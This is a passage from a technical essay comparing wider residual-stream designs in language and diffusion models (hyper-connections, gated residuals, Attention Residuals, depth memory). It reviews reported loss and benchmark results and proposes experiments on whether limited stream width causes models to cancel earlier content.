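However, some changes helped the velocity model more than adding room did. Its FID was 9.99, lower than with four streams, when it had a single stream and one learned connection directly from input to output, so the noise no longer had to travel through the stream. With four streams, assigning each one a different quarter of the patch to carry and predict reduced the FID from 25.36 to 13.25 at the same total width. The original four-stream model may have improved partly because one stream could hold the noisy input almost unchanged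 while the blocks modified the others.

A language model's residual stream carries content that later positions need, but the model doesn't have to reproduce hundreds of random numbers at every position. Its task therefore seems closer to predicting clean pixels, where extra room hardly helped.

### Wider streams in language models

*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) provides the most informative comparison for language models. It starts with a very simple form of widening, in which the model has four streams. Each block reads a weighted sum of the streams, with fixed weights, and the blocks take turns writing to a single stream. This adds four numbers per block and practically no computation. In a model with 25 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them used for each token, it lowered the training loss by roughly 0.01.

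They then compared more elaborate designs on 560 billion tokens. The last row shows their own design, the gated residual, which gives every channel of every stream its own read weight and has no mixing map.

| Design | Training loss | Average score on nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One stream | 1.617 | 50.91 |
| mHC with fixed weights | 1.596 | 52.49 |
| mHC with weights computed for each token | 1.594 | 54.47 |
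| Gated residual | 1.590 | 54.66 |

Lowering the loss by 0.021 reduces perplexity by about 2%, which is useful but far smaller than the change in the velocity model. Computing the weights for each token hardly changed the loss but raised the benchmark average by 1.98 points, more than the 1.58 points from widening with fixed weights. The table gives one result per design, so small differences may be noise.

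Even in the simple version, any benefit from widening combines the effects of extra room and selective access. If every block read the four streams with equal weights, their sum would be the same as an ordinary stream, apart from the weight on the embedding, and the extra width would make no difference. It helps only because different blocks can weight the streams differently, which partly determines which earlier outputs each block reads.

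### Why the gains level off near four streams

*xHC* reports that going from 4 to 16 streams with ordinary mHC, in a model with 2.5 billion parameters, lowered the loss by only 0.006 and required 32% more computation. If room were the main limit, one would expect eight or sixteen streams to help a good deal more than four.

According to the paper, adding streams requires more computation and brings little benefit. The computation needed to predict the mixing weights is proportional to the cube of the number of streams. The benefit is small because each block still produces only one output vector. The block can write 0.3 times that vector to one stream and 1.2 times to another, but it can't write different content to each. Additional streams therefore hold increasingly similar combinations of the same outputs.

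The proposed remedy, also called xHC, gives blocks more to write. It combines each feed-forward block's output with the outputs at nearby earlier tokens to produce three more vectors. To limit the overhead, each block reads all 16 streams but updates only four. With this design, going from 4 to 16 streams lowered the loss by 0.012 and took 4% more computation.

In a 10-billion-parameter model, mHC had a loss of 2.004 with four streams and 1.998 with 16. Adding the vectors from nearby tokens lowered the loss to 1.984. Some of that gain could come from giving the model another way to combine neighbouring tokens. But *xHC* reports that the gain grows with the number of streams, which supports the view that the streams had too little distinct information to hold.

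Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *GHC* that reading is also a bottleneck. With ordinary hyper-connections, all heads in an attention block read the same mixture of the streams. If one head needs early content from one stream and another needs recent content from a different stream, both have to use the same mixture. A head can't separate the two kinds of content where their directions overlap.

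Grouped hyper-connections (GHC) divide a block's heads or neurons into groups, usually eight. Each group reads its own mixture of the streams, and each stream receives its own combination of the groups' outputs. The total number of heads and neurons stays the same. Li and colleagues tested this on a model with 430 million parameters, using hyper-connections without a mixing map as the baseline:

| Design | Loss with four streams | Loss with eight streams | Improvement |
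|---|---|---|---|
| One mixture per block | 2.0351 | 2.0323 | 0.0028 |
| Eight groups | 2.0161 | 1.9966 | 0.0195 |

An ordinary stream gave 2.0713. Doubling the number of streams helped about seven times as much when the blocks could read and write them separately. So a language model can use more room, but most of it is wasted if every part of a block has to use the same narrow connection.

Better connections also lowered the loss without adding streams. With four streams and the same kind of weights, going from one group to eight reduced it by 0.0162, and more than a third of that reduction came from the step from four groups to eight. With four groups there were already as many groups as streams, so the last step can't have worked by giving each stream its own group.

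### What the extra streams carry

A wider stream might carry content that wouldn't otherwise fit, or several near-copies of the same content. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Ablate and Rescue*, using an mHC model with four streams and 781 million parameters. They set two streams to zero at one layer, measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, and then restored one stream. The closer this brought the probabilities to their original values, the less the other stream seemed to matter.

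Averaged over the layers, restoring stream 0 alone undid 80.61% of the change in the probabilities, and restoring stream 2 alone undid 74.78%. Restoring stream 1 undid 66.56%, and restoring stream 3 undid 82.42%. Peng and colleagues conclude that streams 0 and 2 are largely redundant and that stream 3 contributes more than stream 1. They found no pair that needed both streams restored to repair the damage.

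Recovery of 75–81% doesn't show that the two streams hold the same content, because streams that can't replace each other could produce similar figures. If removing either stream shifts the logits by the same amount in the same direction, removing both doubles the shift. For small shifts, the KL divergence used to measure the damage grows with the square of the shift, so removing both streams does four times as much damage as removing one. Restoring one then repairs 75% of the damage, even though neither stream can replace the other. If either could, recovery should be close to 100%. This calculation is only a rough guide, because setting whole streams to zero is not a small change.

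The Qwen Team found a clearer division of labour in the gated residual. Without a mixing map, each stream is a plain sum of past outputs, so they could calculate how much of each block's input came from each earlier block. They compared a 20-layer model with an otherwise identical single-stream model.

One of the four streams received most of its content from layer 0 and changed little afterwards, while the other three mainly connected nearby layers. The first token-mixing block supplied 2.0% of the input to layer 15's attention block with one stream and 13.8% with four. Each of the five models examined had exactly one such long-range stream.

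The average distance between the blocks that wrote content and those that read it hardly changed (3.97 layers compared with 3.91). Connections between adjacent layers and connections across more than 12 layers strengthened, while those in between weakened. The extra streams changed which earlier outputs each block received and, among other effects, protected early content from fading. A single stream can less freely give the same output a large share of one block's input and a small share of another's, because everything in it fades at the same rate.

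The two studies may disagree because mHC averages its streams at every block but the gated residual doesn't. Repeating the ablations on the gated residual would be a useful test. If the long-range stream holds early content that the others lack, restoring one of the others should repair much less of the damage.

### Room, easier training or better access

Extra streams might also help by making a model easier to train, and several designs do improve stability. At four times the best learning rate, the loss jumped frequently in the Qwen Team's previous architecture but not in the new one. The team identifies the gate in the gated residual as a major reason. But adding a similar gate to a single stream lowered the loss by only 0.002 in a 28-layer model, compared with 0.027 for the complete design.

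Short experiments make it harder to rule out faster early learning as the cause of an improvement. Luo, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Multi-Head Attention Residuals*, found that four streams lowered the loss of a one-billion-parameter model by 0.086. They trained it on about 655 million tokens (20,000 steps of 32 sequences with 1,024 tokens each), which is less than one token per parameter, so the wider model may simply have been learning faster. Training a single-stream model to imitate a fully trained four-stream model would help test this. If the single-stream model matched its loss, one stream would have had enough room.

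Learned mixing is the least convincing explanation. The gated residual has no mixing map, yet it performed about as well as mHC, and the Qwen Team found that adding one did not significantly improve results. In the diffusion experiments, replacing the mixing map with separate streams and fixed weights reduced the FID from 13.25 to 11.50.

Access to earlier outputs is a stronger rival to the idea that the stream lacks room. In an ordinary transformer, each block receives only the running total. Attention Residuals, the design by Chen and colleagues, keep the earlier outputs separate and let each block look them up. If s₀ is the embedding and s₁, s₂ and so on are the outputs of earlier blocks, the input to the next block is

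input = Σᵢ αᵢ sᵢ, with αᵢ = exp(q · Norm(sᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(q · Norm(sⱼ))

where q is a query that the block learns in training. This is attention over depth instead of over tokens. If one block wrote 5 and another wrote −5, the next block in an ordinary transformer would receive 0. With Attention Residuals, it could give the first output a weight of 0.9 and the second a weight of 0.1, and receive 4.

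In Luo and colleagues' main test, looking up earlier outputs lowered the billion-parameter model's loss by 0.134, compared with 0.086 for four streams. Letting eight parts of the vector look up outputs independently increased the reduction slightly, to 0.140. The advantage wasn't reliable. On a second collection of text, the version with one query did worse than the plain stream at this size, although its queries also had different starting values. The Qwen Team found no difference between looking up every output and their own four streams; both reached a loss of 1.762. Adding their gate to the lookup lowered the loss to 1.758.

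Looking up earlier outputs also adds a lot of room. By the end of a 36-layer model, Attention Residuals hold 73 separate vectors, compared with four in a typical hyper-connection model. So a gain over the ordinary stream doesn't by itself show that the ordinary stream's problem was finding content.

In a more useful comparison, Li and colleagues found that keeping every output separate lowered the loss by only 0.0041 relative to adding the outputs up in blocks. Their grouped model, with four streams, beat the version that kept everything by 0.0161. So beyond the first few vectors, how blocks read and write seems to matter more than how much the model keeps.

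González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, treat all these designs as ways to store outputs and retrieve them later. Their own version, linear depth memory, keeps an ordinary residual stream and adds a matrix M. Each block stores its output v under a key k, and later blocks use a query to retrieve a combination of what earlier blocks stored. Leaving out the weights that make the memory gradually forget, the update is

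new M = M + (v − Mk) gᵀ

The term in brackets is the difference between the output and what the matrix already returns for that key, as in a ROME edit. The vector g accounts for how the keys overlap, so that M comes as close as possible to returning every earlier output for its own key. At 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters, this design had lower perplexity than a plain stream, mHC or Attention Residuals. The matrix both stores more and retrieves it selectively, so either property could explain the result.

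### Making the stream narrower

The opposite test is to narrow the stream. Liang and colleagues give an extreme example with a small network that isn't a transformer. Its data are points on a flat spiral in a 512-dimensional space, but its residual stream has only 256 dimensions. The network learned to reproduce the spiral when it predicted clean points but failed when it predicted the velocity.

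If a linear output layer turns 256 numbers into 512 coordinates, the predictions can vary in at most 256 directions. The noise varies equally in all 512, so the network must miss at least half of the noise's variance. The clean spiral lies in a plane, so a narrow stream can represent it easily. Whether a stream is too narrow therefore depends on what it has to represent as well as on its width.

The Qwen Team restricted a language model so that each block read only the two streams with the highest gate values instead of all four. Loss and benchmark scores hardly changed during the main phase of training, but the model became clearly worse after later training for practical use. Someone who looked only at the main phase would have concluded that two of the four streams were spare.

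The other restriction was to store the streams as 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. This halved the number of bits the streams could hold but caused almost no loss of quality, so the benefit of the extra streams doesn't seem to come from the additional bits. It more likely comes from having more directions, or more freedom to choose between earlier outputs.

A more direct test of deletion would compare small transformers of several widths on a task where a variable stops being useful partway through the sequence. For example, the model could track which of two rules applies until a later token makes the rule irrelevant. If lack of room causes deletion, narrow models should drop the variable soon after that token, and wide models should keep it longer.

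Even if the narrow model still represents the variable, the residual stream may not have preserved it. Attention might be recomputing it from earlier tokens still in the context. One could test this by blocking attention to the tokens that reveal the rule once the rule is irrelevant. If a probe can then no longer find the variable, the model was recomputing it. A second control would keep the variable useful to the end, to test whether narrow models lose it just because they are worse at the task.

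### Does scarcity cause erasure?

Elhage and colleagues suggested that some components might delete vectors because room in the residual stream is in high demand. Showing that extra room improves predictions doesn't establish this, because a model could be short of room and never delete anything, or delete things for some other reason. If lack of room makes models learn to delete, wider streams should contain less cancellation.

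None of the studies of wider streams discussed here reports this comparison. The Qwen Team came close by calculating how much each earlier output contributed to each block's input. But they measured the length of each contribution, which is the same whether it reinforces other outputs or cancels them. The same vectors could also be used to measure how much of an early output the later ones cancel.

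The nearest evidence comes from the read weights in GHC. Li and colleagues compared weights that can only be positive with weights that can go down to about −0.27. Allowing negative weights lowered the loss by 0.0034 with one group and 0.0106 with eight, and the trained model used many of them. Subtraction therefore remains useful in a model with four times the usual room, but it has uses besides freeing space. For example, if two streams contain the same vector b, reading one minus a quarter of the other reduces b in the block's input and makes the differences between the streams stand out. These comparisons all used four streams, so they don't show whether the benefit of subtraction shrinks as room is added.

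Negative read weights also complicate the measurement, because a block can use them to reduce b in its input without changing b in either stream. No component then has to write −b. Researchers who looked only at the streams would find less cancellation and might attribute this to the extra room. The mixing map causes a similar problem because it can move b out of a stream without any component writing against it. A fair test would use positive read weights and no mixing map, and would measure b both in the streams and in what the blocks read.

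One could train versions of GELU-4L with one, two and four streams on the same data. In the original model, six heads in layer 2 cancel most of the output of L0H2. The versions should share starting weights as far as possible, with several random seeds for each number of streams. In every model, one would look for early outputs that later components cancel, then cut the path between them to check that the later components are responding to those outputs. Comparing only L0H2 would not be enough, because another head could take over its role.

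The count should also separate clean-up, which cancels content that later blocks no longer need, from cancellation done for other purposes. Late neurons that correct an overconfident prediction should do so at any stream width. The same may be true of blocks that remove massive activations, since those large values interfere with other content however wide the stream is. If room is scarce, widening the stream should reduce only the clean-up.

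A model can also save room by not writing unneeded content to the stream. The diffusion network that predicts clean pixels does this by filtering out much of the noise as it enters. Its embedding matrix gives 61.5% of its total strength to the 64 directions in which clean patches vary most, and only 0.04% to the 64 in which they vary least. In the velocity model, which has to keep the noise, the shares are 10.0% and 7.0%. If language models also filter their input, a narrow stream might contain less unneeded content from the start, and so show little cancellation even though room is scarce.

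The diffusion set-up would allow a stronger test because it can vary how much information the model must carry as well as how much room it has. Researchers could measure cancellation in all four pixel models, which use clean or velocity prediction and have one or four streams. If scarce room causes cancellation, extra streams should reduce it most in the velocity models, where the single stream was overloaded. If extra streams reduce it equally for both kinds of prediction, the reduction more likely comes from some other effect of having several streams, such as being able to read one and leave another alone.
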